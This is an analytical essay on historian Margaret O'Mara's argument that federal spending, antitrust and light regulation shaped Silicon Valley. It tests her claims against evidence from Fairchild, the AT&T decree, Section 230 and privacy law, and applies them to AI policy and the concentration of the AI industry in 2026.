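# Margaret O'Mara on Silicon Valley, government and AI policy

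## Who Margaret O'Mara is, and how she says public money built Silicon Valley

Margaret O'Mara (born 1970) is an American historian at the University of Washington in Seattle who writes about the technology industry and its dealings with government. Her best-known book, *The Code: Silicon Valley and the Remaking of America* (2019), covers the industry from the 1940s to the late 2010s. Silicon Valley is the strip of northern California south of San Francisco where much of that industry developed. O'Mara's central claim is that federal money and rules helped build it, and that people in the industry tend to leave this out when they tell its history.

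She thinks the omission has consequences. In the Scholars Strategy Network's *The Past and Future of Big Tech*, an interview recorded in 2021, she described a common objection to regulating technology companies, that they succeeded because government got out of the way. She replies that this history is wrong because government was involved at every stage, first as funder and customer and later through taxes, subsidies and light rules. Most of her work concerns technology in general. She has discussed AI in some recent interviews, but much of what her history implies for AI policy has to be inferred.

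### Career and books

O'Mara worked in politics before she turned to technology. After a degree in history and English, she joined Bill Clinton's 1992 presidential campaign. In History News Network's *Investigating Technology and the Remaking of America*, she recalled that her first job there was to operate the machine that reproduced Clinton's signature on letters. She went on to jobs in the White House and the Department of Health and Human Services. Her curriculum vitae lists her as a policy analyst for Vice President Al Gore from 1995 to 1997. Gore was one of the few politicians of the time who followed the internet closely, but O'Mara worked instead on Empowerment Zones, a program of tax breaks and other help for poor urban neighborhoods that lenders had refused to serve.

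She then began a doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania, expecting to study poverty. She asked what the federal government had done for regional economies in the 1950s. She found some programs for poor areas, but military spending mattered most. "The Big Kahuna was not an economic development policy at all," she told the History News Network. The dissertation became *Cities of Knowledge* (2005), about Cold War science and the universities that came to drive local economic growth. *The Code* continues the story to the present for general readers.

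She also wrote *Pivotal Tuesdays* (2015), a book on presidential elections, and is a coauthor of the college textbook *The American Pageant*. From 2019 to 2021 she was a contributing opinion writer for The New York Times. The interviews she lists in *Speaking & media* run to November 2025 and cover subjects including the trial of Elizabeth Holmes and the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank.

The Financial Times and Publishers Weekly both chose *The Code* as one of the best books of 2019, and it was a finalist for the J. Anthony Lukas Prize. O'Mara acknowledges that its evidence is uneven. Technology companies keep few records or close them to outsiders, so she relied on oral histories, dozens of her own interviews and old issues of Business Week. She found almost nothing on paper about executives' lobbying trips to Washington and had to ask the people involved. Her strength is tracing the money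 and the politics, and she says she is not a historian of the technology itself.

### How the money worked

*The Code* begins its argument with the Second World War and the Cold War, when the federal government started spending more on science and electronics than it ever had before. The money went to universities as research grants and to private firms as contracts, with very little going to government factories.

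Stanford University and the aircraft and missile maker Lockheed drew much of the federal money to the Santa Clara Valley, which until then was famous for prunes. Stanford's engineering dean, Frederick Terman, anticipated the money and rebuilt the curriculum around it while courting industry. Lockheed moved its missile and space division to Sunnyvale when the Defense Department was giving contractors incentives to spread out, so that a single Soviet bomb could not destroy everything. Lockheed remained the Valley's largest employer through the 1980s.

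Private firms then competed for the contracts. O'Mara puts most weight on what happened after they won. A large government order lets a manufacturer expand production, which lowers the cost of each unit until ordinary businesses can afford to buy. In Nextgov's *How Silicon Valley Maintains its Competitive Edge* (2019), she called government "an instigator of the market." A listener's notes on another of her interviews, jzhao.xyz's *Silicon Valley*, similarly describe government as a customer, a catalyst and a kind of early venture capitalist.

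The last step is that the public forgot the government's role. A contract between an agency and a firm looks like ordinary business. Lockheed's engineers could not talk about their secret missile work, so magazines did not write about it. When the personal computer made the Valley famous in the 1980s, the country was electing politicians who praised private enterprise and distrusted the state. *How State Funding Built Silicon Valley*, a 2021 episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us with O'Mara, dates the disappearance of government from the popular story to that decade. O'Mara calls the result the "submerged state," a term she borrows from political scientists.

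Besides contracts and grants, O'Mara counts indirect government support that is easy to overlook, including tax rules and light regulation. Her examples include a 1958 law that created a generous vehicle for early venture investors and the 1965 immigration reform, which ended racist quotas and let in a generation of engineers and founders. She also pointed out in Marketplace's *We love stories about Silicon Valley success, but what is its history?* (2019) that Apple co-founder Steve Jobs went to a public high school that had a computer lab in the late 1960s. Jobs later spent two weeks lobbying Congress for a tax break on computers for schools. Congress didn't pass one, but California did, and Apple's machines went into classrooms across the state.

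The length of this list is a problem as well as a strength. Schools, immigration and tax law helped every American industry, so the claim that government "was there" in this wide sense would be true of any of them. Only the claim about early government purchases is both specific to technology and something that evidence could count against. O'Mara has a favorite case to support it.

### Fairchild Semiconductor

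Eight engineers founded Fairchild Semiconductor in Palo Alto after quitting their jobs under William Shockley, a terrible boss who had co-invented the transistor (the tiny electronic switch that computing depends on). People in Silicon Valley remember Fairchild as the original scrappy start-up. Two of the eight later founded Intel, and another co-founded the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins.

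Fairchild's founders signed their contract on September 19, 1957. *Robert Noyce and Fairchild Semiconductor, 1957–1968* (Leslie Berlin, 2001) takes the date from the contract itself. The timing matters to O'Mara's account because the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, about two weeks later. The American government responded by rushing to spend money on rockets and missiles, which needed the kind of small, light and powerful electronics that Fairchild was setting up to make. O'Mara told the Scholars Strategy Network that government contracts were the vast majority of Fairchild's business for its first few years.

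Its most important product came a little later. An integrated circuit, or chip, puts several transistors on one piece of silicon. Robert Noyce, one of the eight founders, devised Fairchild's version, and the company introduced it in March 1961 with four transistors and five resistors. Berlin gives the arithmetic behind people's doubts about the chip. A circuit works only if every transistor in it works. If a fraction *p* of the transistors are good and faults are random, a circuit of *n* transistors works with probability *pⁿ*. With half the transistors good, only one four-transistor circuit in sixteen works. Even with 90% good, a twenty-transistor circuit works only about 12% of the time, so the price of each working circuit also has to cover about seven discarded ones.

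Few commercial customers would pay that, but the Apollo program would. NASA chose Fairchild's chip for the computer that guided astronauts to the moon. *Fairchild Semiconductor* (Laws, 2017) notes that this computer was the world's largest user of integrated circuits through 1965. In OneZero's *The Hidden History of How the Government Kick-Started Silicon Valley*, O'Mara says there was no commercial market for the chip until NASA's orders drove down the price.

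The figures fit her sequence well. The government bought all the integrated circuits produced in 1962, 72% in 1965 and 37% in 1968, according to numbers that Berlin takes from the economist Richard Levin. But these figures cover the whole industry and do not give Fairchild's own share. They also begin in 1962, when the company was five years old and already the country's largest producer of high-performance silicon transistors, so they cannot confirm O'Mara's "vast majority", which refers to earlier years.

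Fairchild is good evidence for government as a customer but rather poor evidence for government as a sponsor of research. Historians of the company report that it limited the government research funding it took. Its founding money was private, $1.38 million from an East Coast firm, Fairchild Camera and Instrument. Another founder, Jean Hoerni, developed the planar process, which covers a transistor with a protective layer of glass and made mass production possible. O'Mara has better examples of government-sponsored research in Stanford's laboratories and in the internet, which began as a Defense Department project.

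The private money was also partly tied to government. Abort Retry Fail's *Fairchild Semiconductor* recounts that the parent company's founder had built his camera business partly on sales of aerial cameras to the US Army, and that it prospered during the Second World War. But Berlin notes that car makers, oil refiners and tobacco companies were already using semiconductors in the late 1950s or looking into it, so some commercial demand for transistors existed without NASA's help.

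O'Mara's account is thinnest on the step from falling prices to commercial markets. The market for chips that Noyce and his colleague Gordon Moore expected was slow to appear, and Berlin writes that Fairchild felt compelled to make a series of drastic price cuts, until a chip cost less than the separate parts it replaced. Government orders presumably gave Fairchild the practice and volume that made such prices bearable, but the company still had to decide to charge them. Twenty years before *The Code*, Christophe Lecuyer (1999) complained in *Silicon for industry* that most histories dwell on military patronage and pay little attention to the industry's move to commercial customers in the early and mid-1960s. O'Mara does include that move, but in her interviews she tends to give it only a sentence.

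### How much credit government deserves

In O'Mara's account, public money mattered because private firms competed for it and could grow into more than defense contractors. She objects when people take her to mean that government built Silicon Valley by itself. Nobody intended the result. President Eisenhower never announced a science city in northern California, and nobody in Washington had a plan for a technology industry.

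Tom Kalil, who led technology initiatives in the Clinton White House, made much the same qualification when he discussed the book with O'Mara in July 2019. According to *The Valley and the “Swamp”* (Hackford, 2019), he thought federal support was critical, but companies still had to turn inventions into products and put in their own money.

O'Mara's own comparison with Boston is probably the best argument against giving government too much credit. Boston had MIT, an earlier lead in computing and plenty of defense money. By the end of the Cold War it depended on that money more than the Bay Area did, and it recovered less well. She says it lacked successive generations of founders who invested in the next companies, and the specialized law and marketing firms that grew up around them in California. She calls the Valley an "entrepreneurial Galapagos." Since both regions received large amounts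 of public money and only one became Silicon Valley, the money cannot be the whole explanation, but it may still have been necessary, as her argument requires.

### Public research and industrial policy now

Industrial policy is deliberate government action to build up particular industries or technologies. O'Mara's main example, Silicon Valley, is an awkward basis for advice about it because its success was accidental. In *Universities and the alchemy of innovation* (O'Mara, 2016), she acknowledged that hundreds of imitation "Silicon Somethings" had appeared around the world, often falling far short of what their backers hoped.

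O'Mara recommends creating the right conditions and leaving the choice of industry to chance. The conditions in her 2016 essay are money to invest, places where talented people want to live, and institutions that give them time to think and experiment. She argues that in the modern era those institutions are research universities, and that many of the innovations companies later sold began in university laboratories with public funding. She wrote the essay for her own university's innovation office, so its enthusiasm for universities is to be expected. She has since extended her argument beyond research. The University of Virginia's *Titans of Tech* summarizes her view that spending on social programs was a critical part of the Valley's growth, and that the next technology hub will need it too.

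O'Mara doubts that commercial motives are enough to get a country to spend this much. According to the notes on jzhao.xyz, she said that an effort on the scale of the space race probably needs a geopolitical trigger, and that the urgency has to be bipartisan. China is the obvious candidate. She published an essay called *Silicon Valley Can Still Beat China* in July 2019, and in her interview with Nextgov that year she stressed openness over rivalry. She said that the free movement of people and capital was what the United States had done better than anywhere else, and that closing the doors would be "self-sabotaging."

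Her most direct comments on Chinese AI came in February 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that rivaled American ones, reportedly at a fraction of the cost. In Marketplace's *Will DeepSeek disrupt American AI’s first-mover advantage?* (2025), she compared the moment to the late 1970s and early 1980s, when Japanese chipmakers used technology developed in the United States and subsidies from their own government to undercut American firms on price. She also called the largest American platforms' use of capital and energy for AI unsustainable, and suggested that DeepSeek might offer another way.

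The comparison with Japan fits only in part. DeepSeek did build on American work. Tim Fist testified to a congressional committee in 2025 that its core approach came directly from breakthroughs by American researchers and that it ran on chips from the American firm Nvidia. There is less evidence of a subsidy. DeepSeek's money came from its founder's investment business, and Fist quotes the founder as saying that his problem had never been funding, only the American embargo on advanced chips. The price gap was also smaller than headlines suggested. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that the company's figure of under $6 million almost certainly left out the data centers, chip purchases and the salaries of a large technical team, though he still thought DeepSeek had trained its model more efficiently than its American rivals.

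A better argument for public funding starts from research and people. In a Hoover Institution discussion, Elizabeth Economy and Amy Zegart argue that China is copying the old American model by investing heavily in long-term basic science, while the United States has cut federal research spending. This is close to what O'Mara's history suggests, but the link is an inference from her work, and she did not make this argument about DeepSeek.

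In the same interview, she said that the first AI companies, unlike companies in earlier booms, had no choice but to rely on the capital and data centers of the largest American technology firms. This complicates her history, because Fairchild's rich early customer was NASA, while OpenAI and Anthropic depended on private companies. If private firms can now do what the government did in 1960, the case for public purchases is weaker for AI than it was for chips, and the case for public money has to rest mainly on research.

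In March 2023, O'Mara made a strong version of the research case when she posted that true innovation generally comes from institutions sheltered from the market. For AI, that claim holds up much better about where ideas start than about who finishes developing them. The leading AI results of 2026 came from companies that compete hard for customers and investors, but those companies built partly on publicly funded research, often done long before anyone could sell the results.

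Even then, private companies can shelter research from the market without a government grant. The transistor came from Bell Labs, which belonged to the telephone monopoly AT&T, and it spread to other firms partly because a 1956 antitrust settlement obliged AT&T to license its patents. DeepSeek could also afford to do research, with no outside investors and little pressure to make money from its models. O'Mara's post therefore supports federal funding only if one adds that such private shelters are rare, do not last, or keep their findings to themselves. That seems plausible, but the success of AI companies in 2026 is little evidence either way. The public research behind their work goes back decades, and if governments stopped funding such research today, the damage could take about as long to show.

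## What the history of regulation and antitrust suggests for AI

O'Mara also uses her history of public support for Silicon Valley to answer executives who warn that regulation will kill innovation. She answered them most directly in April 2025 in KQED's *The Broligarchy Pt 2*, a podcast episode about the politics of technology billionaires. She said that the mere presence of regulation does not kill innovation, but that innovation may die if "all the power just resides in the hands of a few companies."

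O'Mara was not talking about AI in particular, and the two halves of her claim need different evidence. Her main evidence is an antitrust case. Antitrust law takes power away from dominant companies, so a successful antitrust case supports what she says about concentration. It is much weaker evidence about whether privacy rules or safety tests slow companies down.

### AT&T and the transistor

For most of the twentieth century, AT&T ran nearly all of the American telephone system. A 1913 agreement with the government made it a regulated monopoly, on the theory that only a single network could serve everyone. Its local telephone companies bought their equipment from AT&T's manufacturer, Western Electric, which relied on research from Bell Labs, where scientists invented the transistor in 1947.

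In January 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T, accusing it of shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. The department wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three companies. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) recounts how it got much less. The Defense Department depended on Bell Labs for military research and lobbied hard for AT&T. In 1954 AT&T drew up a list of concessions it would accept, and the settlement largely followed it. Under the consent decree of January 1956, AT&T kept all its main businesses. It had to license its 7,820 existing patents free to almost anyone who asked, license later ones for a reasonable fee, and stay out of every industry except telecommunications.

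This history is more complicated than O'Mara's short version. She credits military spending with building the Valley, but that spending also gave AT&T its best defense against a breakup.

She told KQED that "we would not have silicon in the Valley" without the condition that the Justice Department imposed. The dates don't support that. Bell began offering transistor licenses for $25,000 each in late 1951, according to PBS (1999). In April 1952, more than 100 people from 40 companies attended a nine-day course on the technology. The Computer History Museum's *1952* reports that all 40 companies had already paid for a license, while Watzinger and colleagues count 30 that took one afterwards. Either way, many companies had access to the transistor almost four years before the decree.

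One of them, Texas Instruments, announced in May 1954 that it had silicon transistors for sale, according to the Computer History Museum's *1954*. William Shockley's laboratory, which Fairchild's founders later quit, also predates the settlement. The museum's *1956* dates his agreement with his backer, Arnold Beckman, to September 1955.

O'Mara made a more careful version of the argument in a July 2019 essay for The Washington Post, which History News Network excerpted as *How antitrust laws can save Silicon Valley*. In the excerpt, she writes that the threat of a breakup led AT&T to lower its license prices, which gave other companies an opening years before the settlement. Watzinger and colleagues agree that Bell's managers did not want to draw attention to their market power by charging a lot while the suit was pending. They also quote Gordon Moore, who worked for Shockley before co-founding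 Fairchild and Intel. Moore thought the 1949 suit had allowed the independent chip industry to get started.

But Bell had other reasons to share. Jack Morton, who led its transistor development, argued that the company would benefit from other people's improvements. Watzinger and colleagues concede that the historical records don't establish why Bell decided to license. The lawsuit probably made licenses cheaper and easier to get, but nobody can say whether Bell would have refused them without it.

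Licensing also cannot explain why the industry grew up in California, since Texas Instruments came to the 1952 course from Dallas and Sony came from Tokyo. Shockley went to the Palo Alto area because it was home.

The decree did make things a little easier for Fairchild, which was founded a year later. Under Bell's 1953 terms, a licensee paid $25,000 in advance, credited against a royalty of 2% of sales. That advance would have been less than 2% of Fairchild's founding money.

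### What the decree did for other inventions

Most of the patents AT&T had to give away had nothing to do with transistors, and the decree seems to have mattered a good deal for these. Watzinger and colleagues measured its effect through citations, because an inventor who builds on an earlier patent has to cite it even when it is free to use. They matched 4,533 Bell patents published before 1949 with 70,180 patents from other owners. The matched patents came from the same year and technical field, and later inventors had cited them as often as the Bell patents up to that point.

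The two groups drew citations at about the same rate until 1954. In 1955, when companies could already have known that free licenses were coming, the Bell patents pulled ahead. If *B* is the average number of citations that a Bell patent received per year from other companies, and *C* is the same figure for the comparison group, then the estimated effect is

(*B* after − *B* before) − (*C* after − *C* before),

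with 1949–1954 as "before" and 1955–1960 as "after." Subtracting the change in *C* removes whatever was happening to patents of that kind anyway.

Citations to Bell's patents rose by 17% overall. Young, small companies and individual inventors accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase. They cited each Bell patent 0.058 times a year, 32% more than the 0.044 implied by the comparison group. Citations from larger and older companies rose by only about 6%. Leaving out the transistor patents hardly changes the overall result. The final version, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), reports the same lasting increase in innovation outside telecommunications.

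Citations to the transistor patents followed a different pattern, taking off in 1953, after licensing began. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, attribute the spread to both the licenses and Bell's courses, and find no further jump in citations when the licenses later became free. O'Mara's argument is good, but the transistor is a poor example of it. The decree itself did little for the transistor, though it helped small companies build on hundreds of less famous inventions.

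Free access to Bell's patents did not help AT&T's direct competitors. Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in innovation in telephone equipment, the industry the lawsuit targeted. A free telephone patent was of little use to other manufacturers because Bell's local companies connected only telephones made by Western Electric. The government sued again in 1974, and that case led to the breakup of AT&T a decade later. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* estimates that American patenting in telecommunications then rose by 19%, driven by companies outside the old Bell System. The local telephone companies could now buy from anyone, as ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech, We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023) explains. Bell Labs itself produced about 100 fewer patents a year.

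This complicates the argument of O'Mara's Washington Post essay, whose full headline is about saving Silicon Valley "without breaking up the tech giants." She uses AT&T as her model for that milder remedy, but the remedy failed in AT&T's own market.

The precedent suggests that making a dominant company share its technology helps most in markets the company does not control. If the largest AI developers had to license their models, companies making medical or legal software might gain a lot, but a rival developer would still need computing power and a way to reach customers.

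The comparison also fails in other ways. A patent is a public document, so AT&T gave up only the right to charge for its use or sue over it. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are secret, and a company cannot take them back once they are out. People who have them can also remove safeguards against misuse, a danger with no counterpart in the transistor case. Bell kept inventing after it lost its royalties, probably because regulators let it earn a set return on its investment, an arrangement AI companies don't have.

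Antitrust lawsuits can also take years. The 1949 case against Bell lasted seven, and at that pace a case filed when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would end in late 2029. But Bell was offering licenses within three years of being sued, so a slow case can change a company's behavior long before it ends.

### Does the market correct itself?

In a 2021 interview with the Scholars Strategy Network, O'Mara rejected the argument, often made by people in the industry, that dominant companies lose their power without government intervention. Their example is Microsoft, which crushed the browser company Netscape in the 1990s and escaped a breakup, but later lost its lead because it fell behind in search and other new markets. O'Mara noted that Netscape had already withered away by the time a judge ordered the breakup. She wants government to act as a "countervailing force" because companies work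 for their shareholders, and she compares the present to the years around 1900, when public anger at the oil, steel and railroad trusts led to much of today's antitrust system.

Microsoft's decline in search is a fair point against her argument, though it came too late to help Netscape. She was also too hopeful about Congress. In the same interview, she said she found it hard to imagine that the status quo would last, with five antitrust bills aimed at technology companies before the House. By the end of that Congress, only the mildest bill, which raised fees for reviewing large mergers, had become law.

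### Leaving the internet alone in the 1990s

O'Mara does not think more regulation is always better, and she accepts that light regulation made sense for the early internet. Bill Clinton's White House and a Republican Congress agreed on very little, but both thought government should mostly leave internet companies alone. Those companies were small next to the big telephone companies. She recalls that the big regulatory fight of the time was over how to keep children away from online pornography.

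Congress responded with the Communications Decency Act of 1996. The Supreme Court struck down the act's restrictions on indecent material a year later, but Section 230 survived. It bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of what others post there. A newspaper can be liable for printing a libelous letter, but a website that hosts the same letter generally is not. The person who wrote the letter can still be liable. Section 230 also protects sites that remove offensive material in good faith.

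By 2019 O'Mara thought the arrangement had outlived its purpose. In a New York Times essay that July, *Letting the Internet Regulate Itself Was a Good Idea — In the 1990s*, she argued that online platforms were becoming more powerful than all other media and that "it is time for policymakers to step back in." Fortune (2019) quoted that line approvingly. She told the Scholars Strategy Network that Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, was in sixth grade when the 1996 law passed.

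Some judge the 1990s more harshly. Paul Starr, writing in The American Prospect (2019), blames today's monopolies, surveillance and disinformation on choices to ignore the lessons of the past and leave private power unregulated. Some early champions of the open internet have had second thoughts too. Mitch Kapor, co-founder of the software company Lotus, told O'Mara that he and others had been "so naive." Another early advocate, writing in R Street Institute's *Did the Early Internet Activists Blow It?*, used to think tolerating disruptive speech was always the best answer, and now thinks it is usually the best first one.

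O'Mara's position is more practical than Starr's, but it depends on someone noticing when a company is no longer young. Congress made few changes to Section 230 for two decades, while Facebook grew from a site for college students into a channel for election campaigns around the world.

The AI industry had hardly any early period to protect. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users about two months after its launch, while Facebook took more than four years. Section 230 is also a poor fit, because it covers other people's words, and a chatbot's answers come from the company's own model. The biggest difference is probably that if light rules for AI turn out to be a mistake, much more damage could occur before anyone corrects them. Early websites spread libel and fraud, but they could not help an amateur break into a power company's network.

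### The privacy law that left companies out

In the fall of 1965, Lyndon Johnson's administration proposed merging hundreds of federal databases into one National Data Bank. The administration expected praise for efficiency, but Engelsberg Ideas' *The strange death of private life* recounts that civil rights leaders and the Daughters of the American Revolution both opposed the plan, and that Congress held hearings on computers and privacy.

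O'Mara returned to this fight in a December 2018 essay for The New York Times. In the excerpt History News Network published, *The End of Privacy Began in the 1960s*, she argues that the reformers made two choices that later helped the technology giants grow. They demanded openness about data when they could have limited its collection, and they wrote rules for government but not for private industry. The main result, the Privacy Act of 1974, fits her description. It lets people see and correct the records that federal agencies hold on them, but it does not cover companies that track what they buy.

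She overstates the second point a little, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 did bind private credit bureaus. But Congress passed no similar law for commercial data in general, and Google and Facebook later built their advertising businesses in that gap.

It is harder to say whether a stricter law would have stopped them. European countries had privacy laws that covered private companies well before Facebook existed, and the American platforms came to dominate there as well. Weak enforcement may explain that, but if so, a law alone would not have been enough.

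O'Mara now wants lawmakers to ask whether companies should be able to collect personal information at all, and not only whether they should tell people what they hold. The same question applies fairly directly to AI, since developers train models on huge amounts of text and images that people posted for other reasons. The precedent is a reason to act early, because once a company has trained a model on somebody's data, deleting the original file does not remove what the model learned from it.

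### The case for light rules, and the laws so far

The best argument for light regulation starts from O'Mara's own worry about concentration. If concentrated power stifles innovation, rules that only large companies can afford to follow might stifle it too, and small companies often can't afford lawyers and compliance departments. Mother Jones' *Should We Stop Trying to Regulate Social Media?* (2019) quotes a writer who thought that a year of new internet rules, starting with Europe's privacy regulation, had done more to entrench Big Tech than decades of lax antitrust enforcement. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Case against Social Media Content Regulation* adds that the next challenger to Facebook or Google will need the same Section 230 protection that they had. The institute campaigns against regulation generally, but the point is sound.

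Lawmakers also guess badly about new technology. In 1996 they were worried about pornography, and a detailed internet law from that year would have done little to address social media. AI is changing faster than the internet was then.

The AT&T case does not answer either argument, because the decree put burdens on one dominant company and none on its would-be competitors. A better answer is to write rules that apply only to companies above a certain size. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, does this. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A revenue threshold spares start-ups and defines in advance when a company no longer counts as young.

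California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, likewise requires published frameworks and incident reports, and protects whistleblowers. These are mostly disclosure rules, so they resemble the choice O'Mara faults the privacy reformers of the 1960s for making, though the comparison is not hers. An Illinois law that also takes effect at the start of 2027 goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, as Morrison Foerster (July 2026) explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

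The European Union has the strongest powers of the four. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web (August 2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models...*

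## The AI boom, the dot-com precedent and the position of Big Tech

O'Mara applied her worry about concentrated power to AI in *Big Tech, But Bigger*, an essay that Project Syndicate published in March 2024. She begins in November 1991, when Time magazine ran a special issue about California's troubles. The commercial internet later ended that slump, and she thinks the AI boom looks a lot like the recovery. But according to the essay's summary, the internet "fundamentally disrupted the technology industry," while AI "promises to make Big Tech stronger than ever."

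The tech slump at the end of the Cold War was not much like the one in 2022. In a November 2022 interview on the Odd Lots podcast, O'Mara recalled that the end of the Cold War cut defense spending, sales of personal computers leveled off, and nobody could see the next big product. The 2022 slump came mostly from higher interest rates and too much hiring during the pandemic. In *Even Busts Can Be Good for Tech*, her February 2023 essay for The Information, O'Mara noted that the large platform companies had fallen in value but were still very profitable. So when AI took off, the industry's leaders could pay for much of the boom themselves.

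The internet also disrupted the old leaders less than the summary suggests. In *Why the AI boom is different to the dot-com boom*, a December 2025 New York Times article, Streitfeld names Cisco, Microsoft and Intel as the most valuable companies of the dot-com era. Microsoft is still part of Big Tech, and so is Apple, which is about as old. Amazon, Google and Facebook grew with the internet and joined them. A fair test of O'Mara's forecast is therefore whether AI lets any new company join Big Tech, even if none of the old ones collapse.

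### Why AI might favor large companies

A software company of the 1990s could make another copy of its program for almost nothing. An AI developer needs thousands of expensive chips to train a model, and more computing for every answer the model gives. Most developers can't afford enough data centers of their own, so they rent computing power over the internet from cloud companies. Three companies control roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud computing, according to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026). All three are also trying to lead in AI.

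AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* explains why Amazon, Microsoft and Google can profit whichever AI developer wins. Growth in AI increases demand for their cloud services, and they are rich enough to absorb years of losses on AI products.

The big cloud companies also invest in the AI developers that rent computing from them. Microsoft has put billions into OpenAI, as Amazon and Google have into Anthropic, and some of that money comes back as payment for computing. If a developer does well, the cloud company collects rent and owns part of a valuable business. It has to write off its shares if the developer fails, but it keeps its data centers and its own AI products. TechRadar's *Why OpenAI could become the next Netscape* adds that Microsoft is close enough to OpenAI to learn from it while selling AI to businesses itself.

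The economist Gans explains such advantages through complementary assets, the things a company needs besides an invention to make money from it. For AI these are mainly data and computing, and established companies have a lot of both. But Gans was considering a future in which the models themselves circulate freely. So far, according to research cited by Brookings, closed models, whose makers keep the weights private, account for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue.

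Brookings treats closed models as another bottleneck that Big Tech could control. The figures are at least as good an argument against O'Mara's forecast, because OpenAI and Anthropic also sell closed models. When OpenAI changed how other companies' software connected to GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications faced costly changes. A developer whose customers depend on it that much has some power of its own, even if it rents all its chips.

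### The forecast in late 2026

The strongest public models now come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so two of the three leaders are newcomers.

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from about $6.7 billion in the second and 2.6 times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic took in about $17 billion, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). The figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic counts everything that cloud companies sell on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partners' sales.

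An October correction gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) that OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year. The earlier figure of $70 billion had counted partners' sales in full, as Anthropic does. If the same ratio held for the whole quarter, OpenAI's $10 billion would be about $14 billion by Anthropic's method, still less than $17 billion.

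OpenAI's operating losses exceed its revenue. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that its operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third. Revenue grew faster, so the loss on each dollar of sales fell from about $1.50 to $1.09. These figures exclude stock-based pay, which 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) puts at $2.6 billion for the third quarter. Growth may have paused since then. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026) reports that annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

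A company with such losses needs outside investment. According to Arab News (2025), OpenAI had committed $1.4 trillion to future computing capacity by late 2025, equal to 28 years of revenue at the current rate. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public. That would make them less dependent on Big Tech for capital, but they would still have to rent or build data centers. Anthropic also relies on cloud companies to reach some of its customers, as its accounting shows.

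They also depend on large companies outside Big Tech. OpenAI signed a $300 billion cloud deal with Oracle in 2025, and both developers need chips from suppliers such as Nvidia. Streitfeld reported that Nvidia was worth more than $4.5 trillion in late 2025, while Cisco, Microsoft and Intel each peaked at around $500 billion in the dot-com years.

O'Mara was right that the AI boom would leave the largest companies very strong. But they haven't kept newcomers out, so the similarities she saw with the 1990s have held up better than the differences. Some established companies also seem worried. Battelle Media's *The Rhymes of Tech History* (2026) reports that Microsoft is warning customers away from frontier models and that Apple is suing OpenAI. The author thinks a company nobody has heard of yet may build the most important AI applications, as happened with earlier technologies, but concedes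 that the incumbents are unusually powerful this time.

It is too early to say that the newcomers will last. Ben Horowitz, a venture capitalist who used to work at Netscape, told Streitfeld that the company had 90% of the browser market in 1996. Microsoft beat it within a few years.

### The comparison with electricity

In July 2025 O'Mara was the guest on *Is AI the new electricity?*, an episode of *Booming*, a podcast from the Seattle public radio station KUOW. According to the podcast, the comparison came from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Microsoft had an interest in making the comparison because it was spending $4 billion on workshops, technology and other efforts to get more people using AI.

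O'Mara was wary of such grand claims soon after ChatGPT came out. History News Network's *O'Mara* excerpts a Washington Post article in which she said that AI would automate some tasks and eliminate some jobs, but "isn't going to be the singular force that changes everything." She was more worried about Microsoft and Google racing to put AI into their search engines, because companies break things when they rush. AI has become far more capable since then, so her remark is more useful as a warning about the hype at the time than as a forecast.

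Her view is compatible with the comparison. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor count electricity as a "normal" technology even though it transformed the economy. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species.

Electricity is a less reassuring precedent on market power. An electric utility knew how much power a household used but not which appliances it bought, and after the first few years independent shops sold most of them. The blog After the American Century (2025) contrasts this with today's digital companies, which own several layers of the business and collect detailed records on their customers. Google runs data centers, trains models and sells the applications that use them, whereas no utility controlled every stage from generating power to selling appliances.

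### O'Mara on booms and busts

O'Mara considers crashes normal for the industry. On Odd Lots, she said a boom usually forms when interest rates are low and a new class of products appears that some companies make money from. Investors then get excited and buy shares in weaker companies too. Her examples include the "Space Age" electronics stocks of the 1960s, the personal computers of the early 1980s and the internet companies of the 1990s.

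People tend to declare Silicon Valley finished when a boom ends, which O'Mara calls a "premature obituary." At the end of the 1960s, for example, Lockheed laid off thousands of workers in Sunnyvale, and the local press concluded that the good times were over.

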